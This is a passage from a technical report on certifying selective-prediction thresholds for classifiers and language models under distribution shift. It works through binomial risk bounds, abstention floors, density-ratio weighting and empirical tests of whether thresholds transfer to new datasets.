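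With no errors, the sum reduces to $(1-r)^n$, and the bound is $b = 1-\delta^{1/n}$. At 90% confidence ($\delta = 0.1$), the bound is 5.10% for 44 error-free answers and 4.99% for 45, so certifying a risk of at most 5% takes at least 45 answered examples. It takes 77 if one answer is wrong and 105 if two are. With 1,000 answered examples, the threshold passes with up to 40 errors, an observed rate of 4%. Only answered examples count, so a system that answers 15% of its inputs needs about 300 labelled examples to supply 45 answers.

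This calculation holds for one threshold that the operator fixes in advance. An operator who tries hundreds of thresholds and keeps the most permissive one that passes is more likely to choose one that passed by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* sorts the $m$ calibration examples by score and runs a binary search over the candidate thresholds, so it tests only about $\log_2 m$ of them. It divides $\delta$ equally among these tests. With 1,000 examples there are ten tests, each at $\delta = 0.01$, and the number of error-free answers needed for a 5% target rises from 45 to 90. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, about 5,000 calibration examples were enough to certify a 1% risk with 99.9% confidence. The system then answered 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong.

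Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, avoid dividing $\delta$. For each threshold, they test the hypothesis that its risk exceeds the target $\alpha$. The p-value is the binomial sum above with $r = \alpha$, and a threshold passes if its p-value is at most $\delta$. Testing starts at the strictest threshold, moves to more permissive ones and stops at the first failure. The operator then uses the last threshold that passed.

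*Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) explains why stopping at the first failure is enough. To certify any threshold whose true risk is above the target, the procedure must pass the first such threshold in the sequence, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. The whole search therefore has the same bound on its error probability as a single test, and 45 error-free answers are again enough. Dividing $\delta$ among the 1,001 thresholds in the grid that Angelopoulos and colleagues used would require 180.

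The argument holds even if risk sometimes rises as the threshold gets stricter, but the operator has to fix the testing order before seeing any labels, and an early failure ends the search. A search for a 5% target fails immediately if it begins where the system answers only 30 examples, because even 30 correct answers are too few to establish the target. In an ImageNet experiment with a 15% target, Angelopoulos and colleagues excluded thresholds at which the system answered fewer than 25 examples. They also describe a version that divides $\delta$ among several starting points, which would suit a classifier like EfficientNet-V2-XL, whose most confident answers include errors.

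All of these methods assume that calibration and deployment data share a distribution. If 45 clean answers come from SQuAD, they bound the risk on SQuAD questions, not on questions about the news. Adding an OOD detector does not remove the assumption. Angelopoulos and colleagues certified a CIFAR-10 system that rejects unfamiliar images and returns a set of possible labels for the rest. The guarantee limits how often the system rejects in-domain images and how often its label sets miss the right label for them. The detector also caught more than 99% of ImageNet pictures, but the guarantee does not cover that result, which was measured on only one kind of unfamiliar image.

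### How base error limits coverage

Some targets are out of reach however the operator chooses the threshold. Let $\mu$ be the base error, meaning the error rate when the system answers everything, and let $c$ be the coverage. The base error combines the errors among answered and unanswered inputs. If the selective risk is at most $\alpha$, and at worst every unanswered input would have been an error, then

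$$\mu \;\le\; c\,\alpha + (1-c), \qquad\text{so}\qquad 1-c \;\ge\; \frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

The right-hand side is the abstention floor, the smallest share of inputs on which the system must abstain. Coverage is therefore at most $(1-\mu)/(1-\alpha)$, the system's accuracy divided by the accuracy it needs. The system reaches this limit only if every answer it withholds would have been wrong.

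On the half-and-half test mixtures of Kamath and colleagues, the SQuAD-trained model had a mean accuracy of about 59.9%. With the best possible ranking of questions, it could answer at most 59.9/80 = 74.9% of them at 80% accuracy and 59.9/90 = 66.6% at 90% accuracy. Both figures match the published coverage. Their best confidence score reached 60.0% coverage at 80% accuracy. A better score could raise coverage by up to 15 points, but answering the remaining 25% of the questions at that accuracy would require a more accurate model.

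If base error rises, a system may be unable to meet its target at the old coverage. To be 80% accurate on the questions it answers, the system can answer up to 100% of questions on SQuAD, 51% on NewsQA and 22.5% on SearchQA. If a threshold lets it answer 60% of questions on both SQuAD and SearchQA, at least 70% of its SearchQA answers will be wrong, even if it answers every question it could get right. The invented system from the start of the report had a similar problem. Its base error on shifted questions was 52%, so it could answer at most 50.5% of them and still meet a 5% error target, but it answered 60%.

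*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) recommends calculating this minimum abstention rate before trying to certify a threshold. Averaged over five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the base error was 44% on TriviaQA and 80% on an open-ended version of Natural Questions. To meet a 10% error target, any valid method has to abstain on at least 38% of the TriviaQA questions and 78% of the Natural Questions ones. Kotte also tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target on data without any shift. At strict targets, a standard bound certified a threshold in only 51 of them, and the best of three bounds did so in 80. These counts were low largely because the base errors were far above the targets.

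The floor can be far too low for graded outputs. If every summary loses 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 1 and the target is an average loss of 0.1, the formula gives a floor of 22% abstention. But abstaining on some summaries can't lower the average loss on the rest, because every summary has the same loss. Kotte's sharper version replaces the 1 in the denominator with the largest possible loss, here 0.3, and correctly gives a floor of 100%.

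Under shift, the relevant $\mu$ is the base error on the new data, which must be measured with labelled examples. A small number may be enough to rule out a target. For a 20% target, Kotte's allowance for sampling error is about 15 points of abstention with 100 labelled examples and 5 points with 1,000. The floor cannot be used to show that a target is achievable, because that also depends on the ranking.

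### Two worlds with the same data

Unlabelled inputs from the new distribution are much easier to get than labelled ones, but they cannot replace labelled inputs without further assumptions. Suppose a system answers questions about who holds which public office, and its calibration set predates an election. After the election, users ask the same questions as before. The system's confident answers are still right if every officeholder won again and wrong if they all lost, but the questions are identical in both cases.

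In both worlds, the operator has the same labelled examples from before the election and the same unlabelled questions from after it, so any procedure that uses only these data certifies a given threshold equally often in both. Suppose a threshold is unsafe in the world where the answers changed and safe in the other. However much data of these two kinds the operator collects, a procedure that certifies the threshold at most 10% of the time in the first world also certifies it at most 10% of the time in the second.

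In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general form of this for a classifier's accuracy. Suppose a developer knows the full distributions of labeled source data and of target inputs. From these, the developer can determine an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy only if they can also determine how likely each label is for each target input. Estimating accuracy is then as hard as finding the best possible classifier. The same reasoning applies to selective risk, which is one minus the accuracy on the answered inputs.

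Knowing a little about the shift may not be enough either. Garg and colleagues compare covariate shift with label shift, in which class frequencies change but examples within each class look the same as before. They construct a case where both fit the available data but imply different error rates. In a simpler, invented case, a system calls two sentences duplicates if they share many words. Half the pairs in the source data are duplicates, and 90% of duplicates and 30% of other pairs share many words. In the target data, the operator sees that only 36% of pairs share many words.

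| | Source | Target, if covariate shift | Target, if label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that share many words | 60% | 36% | 36% |
| Duplicates | 50% | 35% | 10% |
| Error rate, all pairs | 20% | 17% | 28% |
| Error rate, pairs that share many words | 25% | 25% | 75% |
| Error rate, pairs that share few words | 12.5% | 12.5% | 1.6% |

An operator with a 20% target could safely answer everything under covariate shift but not under label shift. The unlabelled pairs look the same in both cases, so the operator needs labels or outside knowledge to tell which shift has occurred.

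Garg and colleagues nevertheless offer a practical way to estimate target accuracy from unlabelled inputs. They set a threshold so that the share of source examples above it equals the source accuracy, then use the share of target inputs above it as the estimate. In their experiments on images and text, the estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. An operator could use such an estimate as a provisional value for the abstention floor. But it carries no guarantee, and in the duplicates example it would be the same in both target columns, so it would be wrong in at least one.

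Abstention makes some positive results possible. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) summarises Kalai and Kanade (2021) as showing that a learner can efficiently handle any covariate shift if it may abstain on unlabelled target inputs. Kalai and Kanade's method uses a "reliable" learner, an algorithm that makes almost no errors of one chosen kind. The result does not contradict Garg and colleagues, because covariate shift rules out the election example and the learner can decline inputs on which the source data offer no guidance. But it does not guarantee that the system will answer any particular share of the new inputs.

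### Weighting by the density ratio

Under covariate shift, an operator can estimate target risk from source labels by giving more weight to the kinds of input that are more common in the target. If $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the densities of an input in the source and the target, the weight is the density ratio $w(x) = q(x)/p(x)$, and

$$R_Q(\tau) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_P\big[\,w(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{s(x)\ge\tau,\ f(x)\ne y\}\,\big]}{\mathbb{E}_P\big[\,w(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{s(x)\ge\tau\}\,\big]}.$$

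For example, suppose a system has answered 1,000 calibration questions. Of these, 900 had short passages and 45 of the answers were wrong; 100 had long passages and 20 were wrong. The plain error rate is 6.5%. If 30% of the answered target questions will have short passages and 70% long ones, each short example gets a weight of 1/3 and each long one a weight of 7. The weighted error rate is

$$\frac{45/3 + 20\times 7}{900/3 + 100\times 7} = 15.5\%,$$

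which is the correct risk if the two error rates, 5% and 20%, stay the same.

The estimate is less precise than one from 1,000 target examples, because 100 of the questions carry 70% of the weight. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 200, so the 1,000 labels give roughly the same precision as 200 labels from the target distribution. The exact binomial bound also no longer applies, because the weighted errors do not sum to a count. Certification needs a bound for weighted averages, which usually requires more data.

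Calculating the weights requires unlabelled target inputs to estimate $q(x)$. It also requires overlap, meaning that every kind of input in the target must also occur in the source. If none of the calibration questions had long passages, there would be no examples to weight by 7, and the source labels would provide no information about 70% of the new questions.

The overlap condition is hard to meet with text. NewsQA passages differ from SQuAD's in style, subject and length. The more features the density ratio uses, the easier it is to tell the two sources apart, and the more extreme the weights become. Using only a few features keeps the weights moderate, but questions with the same weight may then differ in how likely the system is to answer them correctly.

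### Requiring a minimum coverage

A certificate for risk alone can be nearly useless, because a system can satisfy it by answering very few questions. Liu and colleagues also require a minimum coverage. The operator sets a target risk $\alpha$ and the share $\beta$ of target inputs that the system must answer, and the procedure either certifies a threshold that meets both or certifies none. They assume covariate shift and a target-to-source density ratio of at most $B$. If $B$ is 5, no kind of input can be more than five times as common in the target as in the source.

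The procedure runs two tests on each of a fixed list of thresholds. To test risk, it gives each answered source example a value of $1-\alpha$ if the answer is wrong and $-\alpha$ if it is right, and weights that value by the density ratio. If the target risk $\alpha$ is 10%, one error cancels nine right answers of the same weight. A threshold passes the risk test if the average is far enough below zero to allow for sampling error and errors in the weights. To test coverage, the procedure counts the target inputs that score above the threshold, which requires neither labels nor weights.

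How much data this takes depends on how ambitious the minimum coverage is. Let $\beta^*$ be the largest coverage that any rule could achieve at risk $\alpha$, and let $s = \beta^* - \beta$ be the slack. Let $\kappa$ be the amount by which the error rate of the inputs just below this limit exceeds $\alpha$. Ignoring constants, Liu and colleagues show that certification needs at least

$$n \approx \frac{\beta}{(\kappa s)^2}\ \text{labelled source examples} \quad\text{and}\quad m \approx \frac{\beta}{s^2}\ \text{unlabelled target inputs}.$$

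The operator uses labelled examples to establish that the risk is low enough, and unlabelled inputs to establish that the coverage is high enough. The risk test needs more examples because stopping short of the limit by $s$ leaves it a margin of only $\kappa s$, which is usually much smaller than $s$. With $\beta = 0.6$, $s = 0.05$ and $\kappa = 0.1$, the formulas give 24,000 labelled examples and 240 unlabelled inputs. Halving $s$ quadruples both numbers. If $\beta$ is above $\beta^*$, no amount of data helps, and the operator has to improve the model or accept a lower coverage or a higher risk.

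These amounts are sufficient, up to constants and logarithms, when the operator knows the density ratio exactly. If the operator knows only that the ratio is at most $B$, Liu and colleagues prove that no valid procedure works across all such shifts at any sample size. Their proof takes $\alpha = \beta = 1/2$ and divides part of the input space into many pairs of tiny regions. In each pair, one region has a higher error rate, and one is three times as common in the target relative to the source. The system can answer at most 44% of target inputs if the common region is the error-prone one in every pair, and 75% if it is the reliable one in every pair. With enough pairs, a sample of any given size contains too few examples from each pair to determine which case holds.

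This is a stronger obstacle than the election example, because here the right answers never change and the distributions overlap. To get around it, Liu and colleagues assume that the operator can divide inputs into $K$ regions in advance, with a constant density ratio inside each. The operator can then estimate each ratio by counting source and target examples. The guarantee depends on the ratio actually being constant within each region. On synthetic data where the ratio varied within a region along with the error rate, the procedure certified thresholds that failed, and nothing in its output revealed the problem.

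The team audited several methods on 1,024 cells, each a different synthetic setting, with at least 1,000 runs per cell. A violation here is a certified threshold that exceeded the target risk or fell short of the minimum coverage. The last column gives the number of cells in which violations were significantly more frequent than allowed.

| Method | Cells with a certificate | Violations | Cells with too many violations |
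|---|---|---|---|
| Exact density ratio | 583 | 0 | 0 |
| Estimated ratio, fixed regions | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Risk certificate without a coverage test | 112 | 107,157 | 108 |
| Weighted conformal prediction | 40 | 60,469 | 40 |
| Estimates taken at face value | 1,024 | 190,914 | 662 |

The two methods with a formal guarantee had no violations. The synthetic data satisfied their assumptions, so this result confirms the mathematics and the code but does not show how well the methods work under real shifts. The other three methods do not guarantee that both requirements are met, so their violations mainly show that the requirements are hard to meet without testing for them. Weighted conformal prediction, for example, controls an average over all inputs, not the error rate among answered inputs.

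The method an operator could use in practice certified a threshold in only 8 cells, because estimating the weights takes so many examples. In one setting, certification with the exact ratio succeeded in every run once there were 16,384 examples in total, while the estimated version needed 1,048,576, or 64 times as many. The two versions also differ in other details, so this factor overstates the number of extra examples needed just to estimate the weights. With about a million examples, the estimated version always certified a threshold with 4 regions, did so in 72% of runs with 8, and never did with 16 or more. Four regions are very few for describing how news questions differ from questions about Wikipedia.

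Liu and colleagues also tried the method on real text, with SQuAD as the source and NewsQA as the target. They fixed the requirements beforehand: at most 10% of answers wrong, at least 60% of questions answered, and 95% confidence. They counted an answer as right if its word overlap with an accepted answer was at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. They ran the procedure 1,000 times with each of two language models, Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and none of the 2,000 runs certified a threshold.

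The refusals were probably correct. The team later used NewsQA's labels to estimate the largest coverage compatible with a 10% risk, which was 5% for Llama and 21% for DeepSeek. Even at a 20% risk, DeepSeek could answer only about 52% of the questions. More calibration data would therefore not have helped. With Llama, the method that took the estimates at face value reported success in 99.9% of runs, but the threshold failed in every one of those runs, with an average risk of 27.8%.

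But a procedure that refuses everything would have done equally well on this test. The method seldom certified anything on synthetic data, so the audit does not show that it can recognise a real shift under which a threshold is safe. The team got the same refusal with 8, 16 or 32 regions and with several values of $B$, but all of these choices may describe the shift from SQuAD to NewsQA incorrectly.

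### Whether a stricter threshold is safer

An operator who cannot certify a threshold might raise it and accept lower coverage. This helps if the system's errors on the new data tend to have low scores. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found groups of inputs for which raising the threshold does not help. They used five datasets in which an irrelevant feature often accompanies a label, and treated each combination of label and feature as a group. The feature is the presence of negation words in MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs for language inference, and a mention of Christianity in CivilComments, where the task is to recognise toxic comments.

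As the threshold rose, average accuracy improved on all five datasets, but results varied for the group with the lowest initial accuracy. On MultiNLI, reducing coverage from 100% to 50% raised this group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, while the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%. On CivilComments, the worst group's accuracy rose at some thresholds and fell at others. On CelebA, where the task is to identify hair colour in photographs and gender is the irrelevant feature, the worst group's accuracy fell as the system abstained more. Using dropout as the confidence score gave similar results.

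The worst group's low initial accuracy doesn't fully explain its slow improvement. For each threshold, Jones and colleagues built a comparison system with the same total numbers of right and wrong answers, but selected those answers at random without regard to group. The real system was substantially less accurate on the worst group than the comparison system, so abstention mostly helped groups that already did well.

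The margin combines confidence and correctness in one number. For a classifier with two labels, confidence is $\tfrac12\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is MaxProb, so an even guess has a confidence of zero. The margin equals the confidence if the answer is right and minus the confidence if it is wrong. At a threshold $\tau$, the system answers correctly on inputs with margins of at least $\tau$, answers incorrectly on those with margins of $-\tau$ or less, and abstains on the rest. Raising the threshold removes both right and wrong answers, and accuracy on the answered inputs improves only if a larger proportion of the wrong ones is removed.

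Suppose the margins in a group are symmetric around a centre $\mu$ (here a margin, not the base error), and let $F(t)$ be the share of margins at or below $t$. By symmetry, the odds that an answer is right are

$$\frac{F(2\mu-\tau)}{F(-\tau)}.$$

Jones and colleagues' left-log-concavity condition requires $\log F$ to be concave to the left of the centre, so $F$ shrinks by a larger proportion with each step further left. If $\mu$ is positive, $-\tau$ lies to the left of $2\mu-\tau$, so wrong answers shrink faster than right ones as the threshold rises. If $\mu$ is negative, the positions reverse and right answers shrink faster. Under this condition, abstention therefore raises accuracy for a group that starts above 50% and lowers it for one that starts below. A bell curve satisfies the condition. A distribution with a heavy tail of very confident errors may not, and then accuracy can fall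 even for a group that starts above 50%.

In a hypothetical case, inputs fall into two groups, and the margins in each are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The mean margin is 1 for the group that makes up 90% of inputs and −0.5 for the other 10%.

| Threshold $\tau$ | Coverage, all inputs | Accuracy, all inputs | Accuracy, large group | Accuracy, small group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
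| 0 | 100% | 78.8% | 84.1% | 30.9% |
| 1 | 50.8% | 89.9% | 95.6% | 17.8% |
| 2 | 15.1% | 94.8% | 99.2% | 8.5% |

An operator with calibration data from this mixture could certify a 10% risk at the strictest threshold. If the inputs then shifted entirely to the small group, more than 90% of the answers given at that threshold would be wrong, compared with 69% if the system never abstained. Raising the threshold further would increase the error rate.

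On MultiNLI, even the worst group gained from a stricter threshold, and on the shifted question-answering data of Kamath and colleagues, more confident answers were right more often. These results therefore do not mean that stricter thresholds usually backfire. But whether a stricter threshold helps depends on how confidence relates to correctness on the new inputs, which an operator cannot observe without labels.

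Training can reduce the problem for groups that developers know about. Jones and colleagues tested models trained with group DRO, a method that uses group labels to even out accuracy across groups. Raising the threshold improved these models' accuracy for every group. This protection would not extend to a shift towards a group that nobody labelled.

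## Tests that fix a threshold and carry it to new data

Without assumptions about how the data shift, no one can prove that a threshold will hold on new data, but thresholds might still hold often enough in practice to be useful. Testing this requires fixing the threshold first and then measuring the error rate on data from a different source.

A system can abstain as often as its operator intended and still make too many errors. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, trained a small network to estimate, while a language model is still working on a maths problem, how likely the final answer is to be right. The system abstains as soon as this estimate falls below a threshold. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, the model Phi-3 gets 16% right without abstention and Qwen2.5 gets 43%. When each abstains on 90% of the problems, Phi-3 gets 64% of the rest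 right and Qwen2.5 gets 91%, so selective risk is 36% for Phi-3 and 9% for Qwen2.5. At the same abstention rate, the best of the other methods tested gets 34% right with Phi-3 and 75% with Qwen2.5.

The threshold in this method represents the value of abstaining. If handing a problem to a person is worth 0.7 of a right answer, the model should continue only while its chance of success is at least 0.7. An operator could set this threshold without calibration data, and it would suit any mix of problems as long as the estimated chances were correct, which the proofs by Davidov and colleagues assume. They also report that the trained network generalises between datasets, but an estimate can be useful on a new dataset and still be too inaccurate to meet a target risk.

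### The same certification with different scores

Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, directly measured the error rates of two small language models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, used as classifiers that choose from a numbered list of options. They fine-tuned each model on four tasks, which were sorting news stories by topic, judging the sentiment of film reviews, answering yes-or-no questions, and answering school science questions. They set thresholds using held-out examples from these tasks and from two proxy shifts. The proxy shifts were another set of science questions (SciQ) and a set of messages labelled by emotion.

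They then carried the thresholds to nine shifted test sets. Three come from new domains: customer messages to a bank, with 77 possible intents; financial tweets, with 20 topics; and exam questions from MMLU. Two contain the familiar news stories, but with some topics up to 10 or 100 times as common as others. The sixth, CLINC150, has requests with 15 possible intents plus "none of the above", which is correct half the time. The last three keep the in-domain questions but rotate the options, reword them or add a wrong option that closely resembles another. Each model has three training runs, which makes 27 tests per model.

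Saeed and colleagues split the calibration data in half, chose candidate thresholds on one half and tested them on the other using Learn-then-Test at 90% confidence. They did this for MaxProb and for a calibrator, a logistic regression that predicts errors from MaxProb, the entropy of the probabilities (how evenly they are spread), the gap between the top two options and the number of options.

They also tried conformal prediction sets. For each input, this method lists every option whose plausibility passes a cut-off, set so that the list should include the right option 90% of the time. The system answers only if the list has a single option. The table gives results for a 10% target, with AURC in percentage points.

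| Model | Method | AURC | Coverage | Selective risk | Violations out of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | MaxProb | 22.9 | 43.4% | 16.0% | 15 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Calibrator | 22.8 | 37.9% | 6.4% | 5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Conformal sets | 22.9 | 53.6% | 24.5% | 14 |
| Qwen3-4B | MaxProb | 9.0 | 55.5% | 7.7% | 5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Calibrator | 9.6 | 55.8% | 4.8% | 3 |
| Qwen3-4B | Conformal sets | 9.0 | 73.8% | 12.1% | 9 |

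On the smaller model, MaxProb and the calibrator have almost the same AURC, yet MaxProb exceeds the target three times as often. On the larger model, MaxProb has the better AURC and about the same coverage, but a higher selective risk. This is possible because the AURC here is an average of nine values, each calculated within one test set. A score can therefore rank answers well within every set while a single threshold accepts too many answers on the hard sets.

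The conformal sets did badly for a different reason, which would apply even without a shift. The 90% is an average over all the lists, so the lists that omit the right answer can be concentrated among those with one option. If 40 of 100 lists have one option and 10 of the 100 omit the right answer, up to 10 of the system's 40 answers could be wrong.

### How hard the tests were

The 27 tests are far from independent, because all three runs use the same test questions and each run applies one threshold to all nine sets. A violation also counts no matter how small it is. In one run on the smaller model, the calibrator's threshold failed on the reworded options with a selective risk of 10.2%, or 10 errors in about 98 answers, and would have passed with nine errors.

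The next table shows how the calibrator's fixed threshold performed on each test set. Base errors are averages over three runs, while coverage and selective risk come from a single run in which Saeed and colleagues drew inputs from each set in streams of 200.

| Test data | Base error, 0.6B | Coverage, 0.6B | Selective risk, 0.6B | Base error, 4B | Coverage, 4B | Selective risk, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
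| Bank messages | 80.8% | 0.0% | – | 43.7% | 0.0% | – |
| Financial tweets | 61.8% | 0.0% | – | 40.5% | 0.0% | – |
| MMLU | 53.5% | 18.2% | 27.3% | 28.7% | 66.5% | 16.0% |
| News, ratio of 10 | 9.9% | 87.3% | 5.4% | 8.7% | 93.2% | 6.1% |
| News, ratio of 100 | 11.0% | 89.0% | 7.1% | 12.6% | 93.5% | 8.6% |
| CLINC150 | 28.5% | 14.0% | 7.2% | 13.8% | 0.0% | – |
| Options rotated | 23.2% | 61.4% | 9.7% | 10.1% | 90.6% | 5.6% |
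| Options reworded | 22.4% | 63.4% | 10.3% | 10.2% | 90.5% | 7.2% |
| Near-duplicate option | 30.7% | 53.4% | 6.5% | 10.9% | 80.3% | 3.8% |

On six of the nine sets, the larger model's base error was between 8% and 14%, so the threshold had few errors to remove. On bank messages and financial tweets, the system stayed within the target by answering nothing. Sets with no answered questions count as zero in the average selective risk, which makes the averages in the first table look better than they should.

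The clearest failure is on MMLU, where the system with the smaller model abstained on 82% of the questions and still got 27% of its answers wrong. A 10% target would require abstaining on at least 48%. Saeed and colleagues attribute such errors to knowledge questions that resemble the in-domain data but that the model answers wrongly with high confidence. The system declined bank messages, which look much less like the in-domain data.

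The team suggests that a single MaxProb threshold does not carry over between tasks with very different numbers of options, and that the calibrator does better because it takes that number into account. They consider this plausible but do not report testing it. Accuracy did fall as the number of options rose. On bank messages, the smaller model was 81% accurate when it chose among 5 intents, 62% with 20 and 19% with all 77.

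The results on individual test sets suggest that the calibrator may simply have learned to assign low confidence when the list of options is long. None of its training tasks has more than a handful of options, and coverage drops to zero only on sets with 16 or more. Abstaining is sensible on bank messages and tweets, where even the smaller model's most confident 5% of decisions were wrong 30% to 60% of the time. But on CLINC150 the system answered none of the requests, even though the larger model was right on 86% of them.

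For models without fine-tuning, MaxProb was the better choice. At the 10% target, its thresholds had no violations on Qwen3-4B or on Phi-4-mini, a model from another family, and the system answered 53% and 49% of the shifted inputs, respectively. The thresholds transferred successfully in both cases, though each result comes from a single run. The calibrator had two violations on Phi-4-mini. MaxProb had seven violations on the untuned Qwen3-0.6B, so the same score and procedure can work on one model and fail on another.

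The full SHIFT-JEV system adds further signals to the calibrator and mostly relies on a threshold certified on in-domain data alone. At a 5% target, it had no violations in 54 tests, but it answered 0.0% of the shifted inputs with the smaller model and 1.4% with the larger one, because in most runs no threshold passed certification. With only 60 to 350 answered calibration examples, the observed error rate had to be below about 2% or 3% to certify a 5% risk. In one run, the strictest candidate failed and ended the search, although later candidates would have passed.

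Thresholds certified on the pooled calibration data did allow answers at the 5% target, but they produced violations. MaxProb had 12 violations on the smaller model and 6 on the larger, while the calibrator had 4 and 7. The calibrator's advantage on the larger model at 10% therefore does not extend to 5%.

### What proxy shifts add

In SHIFT-JEV, the proxy shifts supply training examples for the calibrator and also help to set its threshold. Saeed and colleagues later kept the calibrator fixed and varied only the data used for the threshold. These are the results at a 10% target:

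| Threshold certified on | Violations, 0.6B | Coverage, 0.6B | Violations, 4B | Coverage, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain data only | 4 | 35.4% | 6 | 61.2% |
| In-domain and proxy data, pooled | 5 | 37.9% | 3 | 55.8% |
| Each separately, using the stricter threshold | 3 | 35.0% | 2 | 52.0% |

Adding proxy data to the pool roughly halved the violations on the larger model but did not help on the smaller one. Five of the six violations with in-domain certification came from a single run, whose threshold was presumably too permissive. Because so many base error rates were close to 10%, one permissive threshold can fail on several test sets at once.

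A pooled threshold only has to be safe on average, so accurate in-domain answers can offset errors on the proxies. Certifying a threshold on each source and using the stricter one avoids this. This rule had the fewest violations on both models, but only one or two fewer than pooling, and its coverage was three or four points lower. The team also found it by comparing several rules after seeing the results, and they say it needs confirmation on other shifts.

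A proxy can make the threshold stricter only if the target is harder to meet on the proxy than on in-domain data. At the 5% target, the proxy threshold was never stricter than the in-domain one. Developers therefore have to choose proxies that are difficult in the same way as future inputs, much as Kamath and colleagues' calibrator benefited most when its known OOD data resembled the unknown domain. Long lists of options reduced accuracy more than any other change here, but neither SciQ nor the emotion messages have them.

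SHIFT-JEV also tries to apply the stricter threshold only where it is needed. If an input is close enough to the nearest examples from a known source, the system uses that source's threshold. Otherwise, it uses the stricter of the in-domain and proxy thresholds. This routing hardly changed the number of violations. On the larger model, the number stayed the same at all three target risks (5%, 10% and 20%), and on the smaller model it only fell from 14 to 12 at the 20% target.

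One reason is that the two thresholds often did not differ in the required direction. Another is that distance does not detect some kinds of shift. Rotating or rewording the options leaves the input text unchanged, so the system never sent those questions to the stricter threshold. Individual news stories also look ordinary when topic frequencies change.

Adding distance to the confidence score was worse still, raising the larger model's violations from 9 to 19 across the three target risks. Ren and colleagues had found that distance helped rank summaries from different sources, but on these tasks distance alone predicted errors barely better than chance. Saeed and colleagues explain that a calibrator trained on two proxies learns that the model is usually wrong on unfamiliar inputs, which is true for the bank messages but not for easier unfamiliar requests.

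### Moving a threshold between two sets of trivia questions

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separates threshold failure from ranking failure with a simpler test. It uses 12 checkpoints: four open language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each saved at three stages of training. The questions come from TriviaQA and from PopQA, a set of short factual questions that Moon sampled evenly across levels of popularity.

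Each model first answers every question. In a separate conversation, it then labels its answer true or false, and the probability it assigns to "true" is the confidence score. Moon converts this score into an estimated chance that the answer is right using isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing step function to labelled examples. The system gives the answer if the estimated chance exceeds a threshold $t$.

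A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention $t$ and a wrong answer 0, so answering is worthwhile exactly when the chance of being right exceeds $t$. Compared with never answering, the average score is higher by

$$\text{coverage} \times (\text{accuracy on answered questions} - t).$$

The next table gives averages over the 12 checkpoints at $t = 0.75$. The accuracies in the last two rows follow from Moon's coverage and score figures.

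| Calibrated on | Tested on | Coverage | Accuracy on answered questions | Score above never answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both datasets | Both datasets | 17% | 82% | +0.012 |
| TriviaQA | PopQA | 29% | about 52% | −0.066 |
| PopQA | TriviaQA | 11% | about 89% | +0.015 |

After the system was calibrated on TriviaQA, the answers it gave on PopQA were supposed to have at least a 75% chance of being right, but only about half were. Calibrated on PopQA instead, the system erred the other way, being more accurate than necessary and answering few questions. Changing the calibration data moved the cut-off but not the ranking of answers. The same true-or-false score evidently meant a higher chance of being right on TriviaQA than on PopQA. Moon notes that the two sets differ in topic, difficulty and popularity, so the test cannot show which of these caused the failure.

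A threshold moved from harder data to easier data mostly loses coverage. At $t = 0.5$, the threshold from PopQA still scored 0.142 higher on TriviaQA than never answering.

Transfer was also less harmful when some of the test questions came from the dataset used for calibration. Using OLMo 3 7B, Moon calibrated on 2,540 TriviaQA training questions and tested on 1,000 questions drawn equally from TriviaQA and PopQA. The system scored higher than it would have by never answering at thresholds from 0.3 to 0.75, and slightly lower at 0.9. At 0.75, calibrating on 100 labelled questions did worse than never answering, but calibrating on 200 gave a small gain. These are point estimates for a single model, and the combined score could hide losses on the PopQA half.

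### Changing the threshold in use

A system can adjust its threshold while it runs if its operator finds out which answers were wrong. Kotte compared fixed thresholds with such updating in 16 transfers between datasets. A fixed threshold exceeded the target in 14 of them, and so did adaptive conformal inference, an updating method, at each of the seven step sizes tested.

These were hard transfers, because the base error was always above the target. The study as a whole covers eight datasets, and averaged over five models, the loss without abstention varied widely:

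| Task and dataset | Average loss without abstention |
|---|---|
| Extracting fields into JSON, a structured data format | 3% |
| MMLU humanities questions | 33% |
| Finding names in text, CoNLL-2003 | 36% |
| TriviaQA | 44% |
| Finding names in text, WNUT-17 | 48% |
| MMLU science and engineering questions | 52% |
| Finding names in text, Few-NERD | 54% |
| Natural Questions, open-ended | 80% |

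At a 10% target, the smallest possible abstention rate is at least 26% on every dataset except JSON extraction. A threshold that let the system answer most inputs on the dataset where it was set would be unlikely to meet the target on most of these. The 14 failures therefore show what happens when the new data are too difficult for the target, but they don't measure how often thresholds fail under shift in general.

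The failure of the updating method is harder to interpret, because the rule as printed moves the threshold in the wrong direction. In the notation used here, it is

$$\tau_t = \tau_{t-1} + \gamma\,(\alpha - e_t),$$

where $\alpha$ is the target risk, $\gamma$ is the step size and $e_t$ is 1 if the system answered input $t$ wrongly and 0 if it answered correctly or abstained. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, each error lowers the threshold by 0.009, so the system answers more after making mistakes. Each right answer or abstention raises the threshold by 0.001.

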